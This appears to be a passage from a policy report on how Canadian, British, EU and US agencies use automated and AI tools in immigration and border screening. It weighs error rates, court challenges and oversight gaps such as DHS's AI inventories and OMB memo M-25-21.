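Hellerstein did not decide whether the program exists in the form the unions describe, which software it uses or how often that software is wrong. EFF (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, called the decision the first major ruling in the unions' favor. That is accurate, but the decision was not a ruling on surveillance. The government normally can't appeal an order like this until the case ends.

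The next steps could reveal more about the software than any earlier case did. Hellerstein gave the government until October 16 to file its answer, which must respond to each allegation under the federal rules. The unions may then be able to demand documents and question officials under oath. The government could still try to keep details of its tools secret, as it did in the No Fly List cases.

Most of the unions' claims don't depend on error rates. They argue that the program violates the First Amendment by surveilling and threatening people because of their opinions, pressuring people renewing visas to make their accounts public, and depriving members of other people's speech that they would have wanted to hear. Accuracy is most relevant to their claim that the program is arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge could ask whether the agencies tested a tool before relying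 on it, and whether they considered how it handles jokes or Arabic.

Under Wise's ruling, revoking students' visas because of their opinions would be unconstitutional even if the agencies had a classifier that found every student who had called for a boycott of Israel and nobody else, and the classifier would only help officials find more people to punish.

Revoking a visa because of a mistaken flag might also violate the First Amendment. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a city demoted a police officer because his superiors thought he was campaigning for a mayoral candidate, when he had only picked up a yard sign for his mother. The Supreme Court let him sue because the city had meant to punish political activity, even though it had the facts wrong. Students who lose their visas over a post wrongly attributed to them could make a similar argument, but courts might not extend a case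 about public employees to immigration.

Accuracy matters much more when the government is looking for something it may lawfully act on, such as a genuine threat or a payment to a terrorist group. In those searches, a mistake can turn an innocent person into a suspect, and a better tool or more careful reviewer would protect people. The government would first have to limit its search to those things and then measure how often it finds them.

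## Rules and results in Canada, Britain and the European Union

Canada, Britain and the European Union also use software to decide which travelers and applicants officials should examine more closely. According to public records, these tools sort people by factors such as travel history, nationality and past offenses, not by political opinions. But they raise the same questions about error, notice and review, and the governments have had to answer some of them publicly.

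### How Canada sorts visa applications

Canada's immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has used machine learning to sort visitor visa applications since 2018. It started with online applications from China and India and added a model for all other countries in January 2022, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister. The models find patterns in officers' past decisions, and the department turns those patterns into fixed "if-then" rules.

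If an application fits the rules for a simple case, for example because the applicant has held a Canadian visa in the past ten years, the system approves its eligibility. An officer then checks for security or criminal problems and makes the final decision. The system sorts the rest by complexity and sends them to officers, who assess them in full. The system cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal.

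IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, states that eligibility assessment of simple cases is 87% faster with the system. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* states that this kind of automation has assessed more than 7 million applications across several programs. Neither document gives an accuracy figure.

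The department sends some automatically approved applications back for full human review, which can reveal people whom the software approved too easily. The software can also make the opposite mistake and treat a simple case as complex, which delays the applicant. There is no mention in the briefing of a check for this mistake.

Officers see neither the rules nor the system's analysis, according to the department's impact assessment, which *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail. This should limit automation bias, because officers have no score to defer to. They could still guess that a file without automatic approval has a problem, so the department trains them not to treat the lack of approval as a reason for refusal.

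Another Canadian tool, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, comes closer to flagging applications. Since 2023 it has searched for patterns in applications where officers confirmed fraud or other misuse, and IRCC uses these patterns to select new applications for further checks. IRCC says the results do not go directly to the officers who decide those applications.

### What Canada's directive requires

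Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under its 2023 text, which the government amended in June 2025, a department must publish an impact assessment before using a system. The assessment puts the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact (I) to very high impact (IV), and the department's duties increase with the level.

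IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), an answer to a parliamentary question, puts visitor visa triage at level II. That level requires a plain-language notice that the department uses automation, and a published review by at least one outside expert. It does not require a human to make the final decision, and Canadian immigration law allows automated systems to make decisions. The department's promise that only officers refuse applicants is therefore its own policy, which it could change without breaking the 2023 directive.

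The directive covers even systems that only assist an officer, and it protects foreigners abroad as well as Canadians. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists sorting applications by machine-defined criteria and summarizing a client's information as examples of such assistance. National security systems are exempt, so a tool that searched applicants' posts for security threats might fall outside the rules. Under the guide, departments should still comply as far as they safely can when using exempt systems.

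A published assessment can also reveal very little. In the one for visitor visas, only nine of the 65 questions about risk ask for a long answer. Das and colleagues found that it describes bias tests, audit trails and logs of human overrides but repeatedly notes that many of these materials are not public. It rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", on the grounds that the software only sorts applications and approves some of them.

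The outside review, by Canada's National Research Council, was more informative. The reviewers identified the model as a decision tree, a series of branching questions that a person can follow, and praised its transparency. They suggested trying more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

### How applicants tried to work out the rules

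Das and colleagues then compared these documents with what applicants wrote on Reddit. They collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration, the earliest from June 2021, and used software to group them by topic. Three of the 42 groups, with about 5% of the posts, were specifically about visitor visas. The researchers read the posts in those three groups and coded their themes by hand.

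Applicants were mostly trying to infer what officers wanted. One poster described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover and reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. According to the refusal letter, the friend's finances were insufficient for the trip. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others compared waiting times to predict their own, or wondered whether an American visa would speed up the process. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once was afraid to apply again before the birth.

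Auditors can follow the decision tree, but applicants can't tell what counted against them, a gap the researchers call "epistemic asymmetry". They also found that applicants worried about nationality and money, while the assessment discusses bias testing mainly in relation to gender. Waiting could also disrupt a wedding or a job offer, and the assessment's impact ratings don't capture that kind of harm well.

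The study is good evidence of confusion but weak evidence about the software. People who get a visa quickly have less reason to post, and the visitor visa groups contained only about 160 posts. Officers made all the refusals, so the vague letters may have been unrelated to the triage system.

Applicants now get better explanations than most of these posters did. The researchers collected the posts in September 2025, two months after the department began enclosing the officer's notes with most refusals of temporary visas and permits. The department extended the practice to most permanent residence refusals in May 2026, according to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025). It can remove sensitive parts of the notes. Applicants also can't learn from the notes how the triage system sorted their file, because the officer who writes them doesn't know.

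### Software-assisted refusals in the Federal Court

A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court for permission to challenge the decision. The judge considers whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair, and if either was flawed, usually sends the case back for a new decision.

Most of the cases about software concern Chinook, an Excel-based tool that displays application data and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal, which they can adapt. The department says Chinook does not use AI or recommend decisions. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) reviews five of the cases.

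| Case | Complaint | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Haghshenas* (2023) | AI helped to make the decision | An officer made it, so the use of AI did not matter |
| *Raja* (2023) | Chinook made the review too hasty to be fair | No evidence that it caused an omission |
| *Safarian* (2023) | The reasons were mostly boilerplate | Boilerplate is allowed, but these reasons were illogical |
| *Khosravi* (2023) | The officer ignored a detailed study plan | The officer had not considered it adequately |
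| *Mehrara* (2024) | The officer ignored evidence, and Chinook records were missing | The refusal was unreasonable, but the records were not needed |

Applicants won by showing that the reasons didn't fit the evidence, not by attacking the software in general. In a later judgment, the Federal Court again dismissed complaints about Chinook as "vague and speculative". This approach is fair to an officer who used a spreadsheet and read the file properly. It also lets applicants win by showing that a reason was bad, without having to understand the software.

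However, it gives them little chance to find out what the software did. The applicants in *Mehrara* wanted the officer's working notes, the underlying spreadsheet and any risk indicators attached to their file. The judge held that the case could be decided without them, and the evidence showed that no risk indicator had affected the decision. He also warned that routinely deleting material generated by Chinook was not best practice. A judge will order the records only if an applicant has some sign that software caused an error, and that sign may exist only in the records.

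*Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of the case on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, concludes that court review is a poor way to learn about government software. It suggests freedom of information requests and changes to the law instead.

One applicant found an error by reading her refusal letter. Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of aging, applied for permanent residence while working at McMaster University. In February 2026 the department refused her because her duties did not match the work experience she claimed, but the letter listed duties that were not hers, including assembling control circuits and building robot panels (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

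The letter included a disclaimer that an officer had verified all content produced by generative AI and that AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to a Toronto Star report quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*. If the software invented the duties, the officer's check failed. The briefing note from the same month bars generative AI "in support of decision-making", yet lists creating summaries among its uses. A false summary can still affect a decision if an officer relies on it.

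People can also cite rulings that don't exist. In November 2026 a judge overturned a decision to remove a man's refugee status because the refugee board had quoted a nonexistent court ruling. The man's lawyer blamed carelessness, not AI, and the board says it tells members not to use AI in their decisions (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*). Whatever caused the mistake, it came to light because the board had to write down its reasons.

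Immigration cases in Canada's Federal Court have more than quadrupled since 2020, and some lawyers blame automation, according to Global News' *Immigration lawyers say automation is partly driving a massive Federal Court backlog* (2026). The rise could also reflect more applications or stricter policies. Winning in court doesn't guarantee a visa. A lawyer told radio station CJME about an Afghan client who won and was then refused again.

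### Three British tools

From 2015, Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications green, amber or red. Red applications got more scrutiny than green ones. An applicant's nationality could worsen the rating, and the department kept its list of suspect nationalities secret. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with Foxglove, a group that brings cases about technology. They argued that it discriminated by race and created a feedback loop, because refusals could help keep a country on the list, which led to more refusals.

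The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a judge could rule, and promised a redesign, but did not accept that the tool was unlawful. The feedback argument applies to any model that learns from officials' past decisions, including Canada's. If officers have been too strict with one group, the model may learn to automatically approve fewer applicants from that group.

The Home Office now uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which people officials should consider first for removal or other enforcement action. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International through freedom of information requests show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. This makes accepting easier, which could encourage automation bias. According to Privacy International, the Home Office doesn't tell people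 that the tool has processed their data.

The department has also tested a language model that summarizes asylum interviews. Its 2025 evaluation found that the summaries saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. However, staff removed 9% of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript. Fewer than half of the users who gave feedback said the tool provided the correct information.

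The 9% may include statements that are true but lack a reference, and it excludes any mistakes the staff missed. Omissions are especially hard to notice in a summary, and in an asylum case one missing detail can make a truthful account seem inconsistent.

British law on automated decisions changed in February 2026, when the main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. The law now generally allows significant decisions made solely by software, which it used to generally ban, with tighter limits on the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. The person affected must receive information about the decision and be able to respond, ask for human intervention and contest it.

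These safeguards apply only if no human was meaningfully involved. Officials make the final decision when either current tool is used, so the Home Office can argue that the safeguards don't apply. Anyone disputing this would have to show that the official's approval was a formality, which they can hardly do without knowing that software was used.

### Five out of six passenger matches

Airlines send data on people flying into or out of the EU to national police units, which compare it with watchlists and risk profiles (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024, *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders*). A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on it in June 2022.

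The Court noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six of the people the software identified in 2018 and 2019. European Commission figures for 2019 are similar. The software selected 0.59% of passengers, and the units passed on 0.11% to other authorities. Out of a million passengers, that is 5,900 matches, of which reviewers confirmed about 1,100. If the reviewers were right, the software wrongly matched fewer than one passenger in 200, but most of its matches were wrong because so few passengers were of interest to the police.

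These figures don't show whether the remaining 1,100 people had done anything wrong or how many offenders the software missed. But the reviewers rejected five out of six matches, which suggests that they were not simply approving whatever the software produced. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, by contrast, accepted most of the wrong suggestions.

The Court upheld the system but interpreted the law strictly. Before the authorities act on a match, a person must review it individually using clear and objective criteria, and the result of that review overrides the software's. The profiles must target terrorism or serious crime and take account of evidence in a passenger's favor. They may not be based on political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

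The law also requires police to set the profiles' criteria in advance. The Court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria without human intervention or review. It was concerned that people might be unable to explain why such a system had matched a passenger, which would make a challenge in court ineffective. The restriction does not cover every use of machine learning. A model like Canada's, which helps staff draft fixed rules, might be acceptable if people reviewed the rules before using them.

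In a court case, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works. The passenger must also be able to examine them, except where state security is at risk. The applicants in *Mehrara* received less access than this.

### ETIAS and the AI Act

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors who don't need a visa, such as American tourists. Applicants must give details of their education, occupation, serious criminal convictions and stays in conflict zones. The system checks these against databases, a watchlist and risk profiles. If nothing matches, it grants the authorization automatically. Staff at the EU border agency Frontex verify any match, and a national office then decides whether to refuse the application. The office must state the grounds for a refusal, and the applicant can appeal in that country. As with the passenger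 profiles, the rules forbid profiling by political opinion.

The launch has been delayed repeatedly. Yang and colleagues gave 2025 as the planned year, and the EU later rescheduled it for the last quarter of 2026. For a transitional period of at least six months after the launch, border guards will not turn people away just for lacking an authorization. It will therefore take time to learn how often the profiles are wrong or how many people appeal.

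The EU's AI Act classes several uses of AI in migration as high-risk, including lie detectors like the one tested in iBorderCtrl, assessments of the risk a traveler poses, and tools that help officials examine asylum, visa or residence applications. A classifier that rated visa applicants' posts would very probably qualify, as would Germany's dialect software.

Providers of high-risk systems must test them and state their accuracy in the instructions for users. Public authorities must assign trained people to oversee the systems and tell applicants when AI helps to decide their cases. People can also ask for an explanation of a system's part in a decision that seriously affects them. But migration authorities register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, and the accuracy figures go to the authority rather than the applicant.

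These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment adopted in June 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry association Leaseurope. Older systems may have until 2030. A guide that the software company Dastra wrote before the amendment passed gives deadlines of August 2, 2030, for public authorities and December 31, 2030, for the EU's large databases, which include ETIAS.

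### Rights on paper and in use

| | Canada | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published error figures | None in the visa triage briefings | 9% of asylum summaries inaccurate or missing references; none for enforcement | At least 5 in 6 passenger matches rejected |
| Notice of software | General public notice | Individual notice only if the decision is solely automated | Duty to tell applicants from December 2027 |
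| Reasons | Officer's notes with most refusals | With visa and asylum refusals, but not for being an enforcement priority | Grounds for an ETIAS refusal; AI explanation from December 2027 |
| Human review | Officers make all refusals | Officials decide, and need not explain agreeing with the enforcement tool | Required for every passenger match and ETIAS match |
| Appeal | Federal Court, with permission | Tribunal for asylum; usually only court review for visitor visas | National courts |

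The best evidence of individuals using their rights comes from Canada, where they have used the right to adequate reasons far more successfully than any right to information about software. Administrative Law Matters reported no known Canadian case in which the reasons themselves had shown that automation made a decision unreasonable or unfair.

In Britain and the EU, organizations brought the main challenges. This makes sense when people don't know that software has singled them out, and one successful case can help everyone the software affects. The British charity got the streaming tool withdrawn for all applicants, though without a ruling that others could cite. By contrast, thousands of students accused of cheating in English tests appealed individually, because the Home Office had told them what it suspected.

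The passenger-data ruling gives travelers strong rights in court, but the published figures include only the number of matches, not how many people contested one. EU countries must report how many passengers their software selects for further examination. Without that requirement, the Court might not have known that reviewers rejected most of the matches.

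## How well US agencies govern the AI they use

American agencies also have to report on the AI they use, but not on how often it makes mistakes. Vought (2025), director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the current rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum, M-25-21, replaced a Biden-era one on April 3, 2025. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

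AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including social media monitoring by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreigners who want to enter or stay in the country, and translations that directly inform a decision. Software that searched students' posts for grounds to revoke their visas would probably be presumed high-impact.

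The table compares the memo's seven safeguards with what Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that inspects travelers, reported about a social media tool. The right-hand column comes from *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in the AI inventory that DHS posted in January 2026.

| Safeguard | What the memo requires | CBP's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Tests that reflect expected real-world results | In progress |
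| Impact assessment | Purpose, data quality, effects on civil liberties, and an internal independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring | Tests and periodic human review after launch | In progress |
| Training | Regular training in how to interpret the output | In progress |
| Human oversight | Suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | An officer reviews results; fail-safe "not applicable" |
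| Appeals | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | Established |
| Feedback | A way for users and the public to comment, where appropriate | In progress |

CBP had been using the tool since January 2025, but it was not yet breaking the rules because agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document the safeguards. After that date, they had to stop using any high-impact tool that did not comply.

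An agency that can't see a vendor's code must still test the product, for example by running queries and examining the results. But the memo sets no minimum accuracy, and agencies don't have to publish an error rate. Even a completed entry would show only that CBP had tested the tool, not how well the tool performed.

### Ways around the safeguards

The memo does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact rules. The State Department calls every visa decision a national security decision, but that alone would probably not exempt its software, because the legal definition of a national security system mainly covers classified systems and those used for intelligence or military purposes.

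Small, short pilots are exempt too, if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. The officer who approves these exemptions and waivers is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency.

The memo's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. It would probably exclude a simple keyword search of posts, as well as the database matching that preceded the mass termination of student records, if that matching used fixed rules.

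The phrase "principal basis" gives agencies the most discretion. They can decide that a use on the list doesn't meet the definition of high-impact. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that by January 2026 DHS had done so for 46 of its active uses and had classed 51 as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records. DHS reasoned that the tool only produces addresses, but a wrong address could send officers to the wrong home.

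Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who studies the inventories, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI rules, said it can be hard to tell whether AI was the principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI was part of the process at all.

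Just Security reported that DHS exempted some tools under the earlier rules because a person reviewed their output. Under M-25-21, human review alone doesn't exempt a tool, since a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. CBP classed its social media tool as high-impact even though an officer reviews the results.

Most AI uses in the stricter category have stayed there under the new wording. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories. Of those that agencies had previously classed as affecting rights or safety, 175 (85%) were still classed as high-impact and 32 were not. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies classed another eight uses as high-impact for the first time.

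The memo creates no rights for the public, so noncitizens can't enforce its requirements themselves. A student who lost a visa because an untested tool misread a post would need another legal basis to sue.

### Speech screening in the inventories

CBP's tool, from a vendor listed as NexisXplore, translates text and recognizes objects and images. It also searches for a person's other accounts, phone numbers and email addresses, which an analyst compares with government records. The only potential harm listed in the entry is that the AI could "mis-label an object". Linking a stranger's account to a traveler, or mistranslating a post, seems a more serious risk for this kind of tool.

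The entry also doesn't describe the appeal process. If CBP means the redress program for travelers, a foreign student with a visa would not be entitled to the fuller letters that some people on the No Fly List receive, and might never learn that a post was the problem.

ICE uses a language model to summarize and categorize tips from the public. DHS classes this use as "not high-impact" in *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*. Analysts get the summary before they review the tip's details. This saves time, but a summary that presented sarcasm as a threat could affect how they read those details.

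The State Department has disclosed less about speech screening. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally of OMB's data, counts 60 State Department systems, three of them high-impact, but doesn't name those three. An older inventory from the Department of State (2025) lists software that groups text by theme, which staff had applied to social media posts. The entry describes finding common topics rather than judging individuals.

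A tool can be missing from an inventory without anyone hiding it. The Department of State collects entries once a year, according to its *DOS Compliance Plan with OMB M-24-10* (2024), so a product adopted in the spring might not appear until the following winter. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies certify some uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one, unless they have determined that a use is high-impact. A licensed search tool could therefore go unlisted if the department decided that the tool's output was never the principal basis for a revocation.

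Agencies can also remove entries from their AI inventories. FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory* described earlier deletions, including a pilot for checking deliveries of foreign aid.

### What changed after the deadline

DHS missed the April deadline for reporting its safeguards and posted an updated AI inventory in July 2026. The update filled in most of the missing information about high-impact tools, so CBP's social media entry may be more complete now than it was in January. But according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), some entries had become less informative.

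CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard information it had reported. ICE reclassified its license plate reader as a pilot, which can exempt a tool from the rules, although the reader had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the entry's safeguard information, all of which had read "in-progress". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, noted that the files contain less information when DHS decides a system is less risky.

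Bowman gave DHS credit for other changes. It published much more about a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews, including the tool's vendor and risks. The new entry also showed that the tool had been running since June 2025, a year before the inventory listed it as deployed.

AI Analytics found 445 high-impact systems across the government in OMB's data. Agencies reported an established way to appeal for only 16 of them. They reported that the process was in progress for 78 and not applicable for 34, and gave no answer for 317. Agencies had reported completed testing for 45 systems.

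An agency may have done the work but left the entry blank. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of the 445 systems, so its reporting habits can distort the total. Still, Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use lacked some of the required information. In January 2026 the FBI had not completed the required safeguards for any of its deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop.

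In May 2025, ICE agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people by their faces and fingerprints. According to FedScoop, ICE still had not finished assessing the app's impact or set up a way for people to contest a match eight months later.

### Auditors and the offices they depend on

GAO found in 2023 that most agencies' AI inventories were incomplete or inaccurate, and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. The following year it reviewed the two AI systems that DHS had listed for cybersecurity. One was not AI, and DHS had fully followed four of 11 recommended practices for the other. GAO made eight recommendations in that review, and DHS agreed with all of them.

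The department's inspector general reported in January 2025 that DHS had appointed a chief AI officer and issued policies, but still needed better ways to track its AI and make sure staff used it properly. The report made 20 recommendations, and DHS again agreed with all of them.

Other agencies have similar problems. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency to set up a governance board and classify its high-impact AI uses better. Agencies also have far more AI to oversee. GAO counted 282 uses of generative AI in 2024 at a group of agencies that included DHS and State, up from 32 the year before.

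These audits examined inventories, policies and procedures. They can show that an agency hasn't documented a test of an AI system, but not how often the system makes errors.

Several of the offices that might follow up have become weaker since 2025. In January 2025, President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the State Department's but not Homeland Security's. Judge Reyes, who also heard the Patel case, later ruled that such firings had broken the law but did not reinstate the officials who sued. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also lost its quorum of three in January 2025 and had not regained it in 2026.

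In March 2025 DHS moved to eliminate its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which had about 150 employees and investigated complaints against the department. Advocacy groups sued. In May the department said it would continue the work the law requires, and it kept the office open with a much smaller staff. M-25-21 relies on offices like this one, because it requires each large agency's AI governance board to include people responsible for civil rights and civil liberties.

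Human review also takes staff. An official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a person involved in AI decisions "untenable" after job cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An immigration agency that relies on officers to catch mistakes faces the same constraint if it flags more people without hiring more reviewers. AI specialists are also scarce. By Brookings' count, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and April 2026, compared with 318 listings in 2024 alone.

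### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

ICE has used the Risk Classification Assessment since about 2013 to help decide whether to detain people during their immigration cases. The tool rates how likely a person is to flee or endanger the public, and it could originally recommend detention or release. In 2015 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that it was time-consuming and not effective in determining whom to release.

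Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the software the year before so that it could no longer recommend release. The New York Civil Liberties Union and the Bronx Defenders sued over what they said was a policy of detaining nearly everyone arrested in the New York area. According to their complaint, officials there released about 47% of people rated low-risk from 2013 to June 2017, but only about 3% from then until September 2019. In 2020 Judge Hellerstein ordered ICE to stop applying the policy.

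The tool still rated people as low-risk, but the rating made almost no difference, so a more accurate score would have helped few of them. The change also made the tool harder to evaluate, because officials can compare the ratings with missed hearings only for people they release. If they detain nearly everyone, they lose most of this evidence.

ICE later added a second tool, the Hurricane Score, which rated people it was monitoring outside detention from one to five according to how likely they were to abscond. DHS did not plan to tell the person or their lawyer the result, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's*. ICE first used the score in February 2019 and had retired it by July 2026. Wirtschafter guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. ICE could have shown whether it helped by publishing a comparison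 of the scores with who actually absconded.

### Citizenship checks and ICE recruits

SAVE is a USCIS service that lets government agencies check a person's citizenship or immigration status. In 2025 the administration expanded it so that states could check whole voter rolls using Social Security numbers. Texas used it to check more than 18 million registered voters and announced in October that it had found 2,724 "potential noncitizens".

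In Travis County, which includes Austin, officials said that about a quarter of the 97 people on their list had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driver's license agency. If that proof was valid, precision in the county was at most about 75%. The error rate among all voters was still tiny, because even if all 2,724 people flagged had been citizens, SAVE would have wrongly flagged about one voter in 6,600. Outdated Social Security records are a likely source of such errors, because they may not show that an immigrant has since become a citizen.

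Texas counties wrote to the people on their lists and gave them 30 days to prove their citizenship before canceling their registrations. This was better than what foreign students got before the government terminated their records. But voters had the burden of proof, and the state could have found some of the mistakes by checking its own driver's license files first.

USCIS also uses machine learning to match names, birth dates and identifiers across SAVE and E-Verify, which checks whether people may work. The law firm Cozen O'Connor warns in *Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications* that minor inconsistencies can trigger flags and delay applications, but it gives no error rate.

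In the third case, the software's mistake hurt the agency itself. ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers in 2025 and used an AI tool to find recruits with police experience, who were supposed to take a four-week online course instead of attending an academy for about eight weeks. Officials told NBC News in January 2026 that the tool picked out people whose résumés contained the word "officer", including compliance officers. It put most of the new applicants in the experienced group, and some went to field offices without proper training.

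ICE noticed the problem that fall, after the tool had sorted recruits. The officials did not say how many had missed training. Checking 50 résumés by hand would probably have exposed the mistake before anyone reported for duty, because the tool was wrong about such a large share.

That January, ICE began using a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4 to score résumés before its pre-deployment testing was finished. It may not have been the same tool. ICE had retired it by July. A month later, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). An agency that followed this advice might no longer have to run the memo's tests on a tool like ICE's.

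### From immigration screening to higher-stakes AI

If agencies haven't measured the errors of fairly simple immigration tools, they may also struggle to govern AI that runs critical infrastructure, supports military decisions or could be dangerous in itself. Brookings comes closest to making this argument, in a report that describes shortages of expertise across the government and warns that AI adds to older problems with technology. Staff can trace an unexpected database result step by step, but may be unable to work out why a model flagged someone. AI also changes so fast that a pilot can be out of date before an agency expands it.

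The immigration record fits this account. Homeland Security ran its first social media screening pilots without deciding what would count as success, and the FBI left people on the watchlist for years after closing their cases. These problems arose under different administrations and without advanced AI. An agency that doesn't check whether a search tool found the right person's account has little practice evaluating tools that are harder to test.

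Others attribute the failures to policy. In an article published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2026), Vaman Kidambi argues that Öztürk's detention resulted from a deliberate effort to find people with pro-Palestinian views, not from a bureaucratic error. Her file supports this, since the department revoked her visa despite its own reviewer's doubts. The change to ICE's detention tool also looks like policy. *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) quotes a federal judge who wrote early in 2026 that ICE had probably violated more court orders in one month than some agencies had in their entire history.

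Policy can't explain every failure. ICE had no reason to want untrained recruits. A Coast Guard tool that spots people in the water had been operational since September 2024, but DHS listed it as a pilot, an error with no obvious political motive.

If agencies fail to test their AI tools mainly because they choose not to, they may be more capable than their record suggests, and a different policy could produce better results quickly. But a government that can test its tools and prefers not to could make the same choice about more dangerous ones, so the remedy would have to include outside inspectors and courts as well as more engineers.

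Immigration law may also make the record unrepresentative. Kidambi describes how courts have long deferred to Congress and the president on immigration, and agencies have less reason to keep good evidence if courts rarely ask for it. Outside immigration, courts let Houston's teachers challenge their scores and found Idaho's Medicaid formula too unreliable.

Michigan's unemployment agency made thousands of false fraud findings even though claimants had due process rights, which helped them mainly after the damage was done. Courts tend to defer to the government on military and intelligence matters, as they do on immigration, so immigration may be a better guide to AI in those areas than in hospitals or benefits offices.

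Agencies also differ in expertise. NASA told FedScoop that strict safety standards for human spaceflight keep most of its AI in research and that it completed an impact assessment for every use. This is NASA's own account, but it suggests an organization used to testing equipment before lives depend on it. Regulating AI developers takes different skills, because a regulator has to evaluate other organizations' models instead of running its own. Missing paperwork at ICE is therefore weak evidence about how well a specialized safety institute would evaluate those models.

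The inventories could help separate these explanations if agencies filled them in. DHS runs some tools that serve disputed policies and others, like the Coast Guard's, that hardly anyone opposes. If both kinds lack tests, a shortage of skill or staff is the more likely cause, whereas missing tests mainly in the disputed tools would suggest that policy is the cause. Comparing immigration tools with those for veterans' benefits, where people have stronger rights to a hearing, would help show how much the law matters. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from listing their uses, so the public can't make these comparisons for some of the highest-stakes AI.

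Internal documents would be more direct evidence. If staff had proposed measuring a tool's errors and their superiors had refused, that would suggest intent, while emails showing that nobody knew how to measure them would suggest incapacity. The unions' lawsuit may let them request such records.
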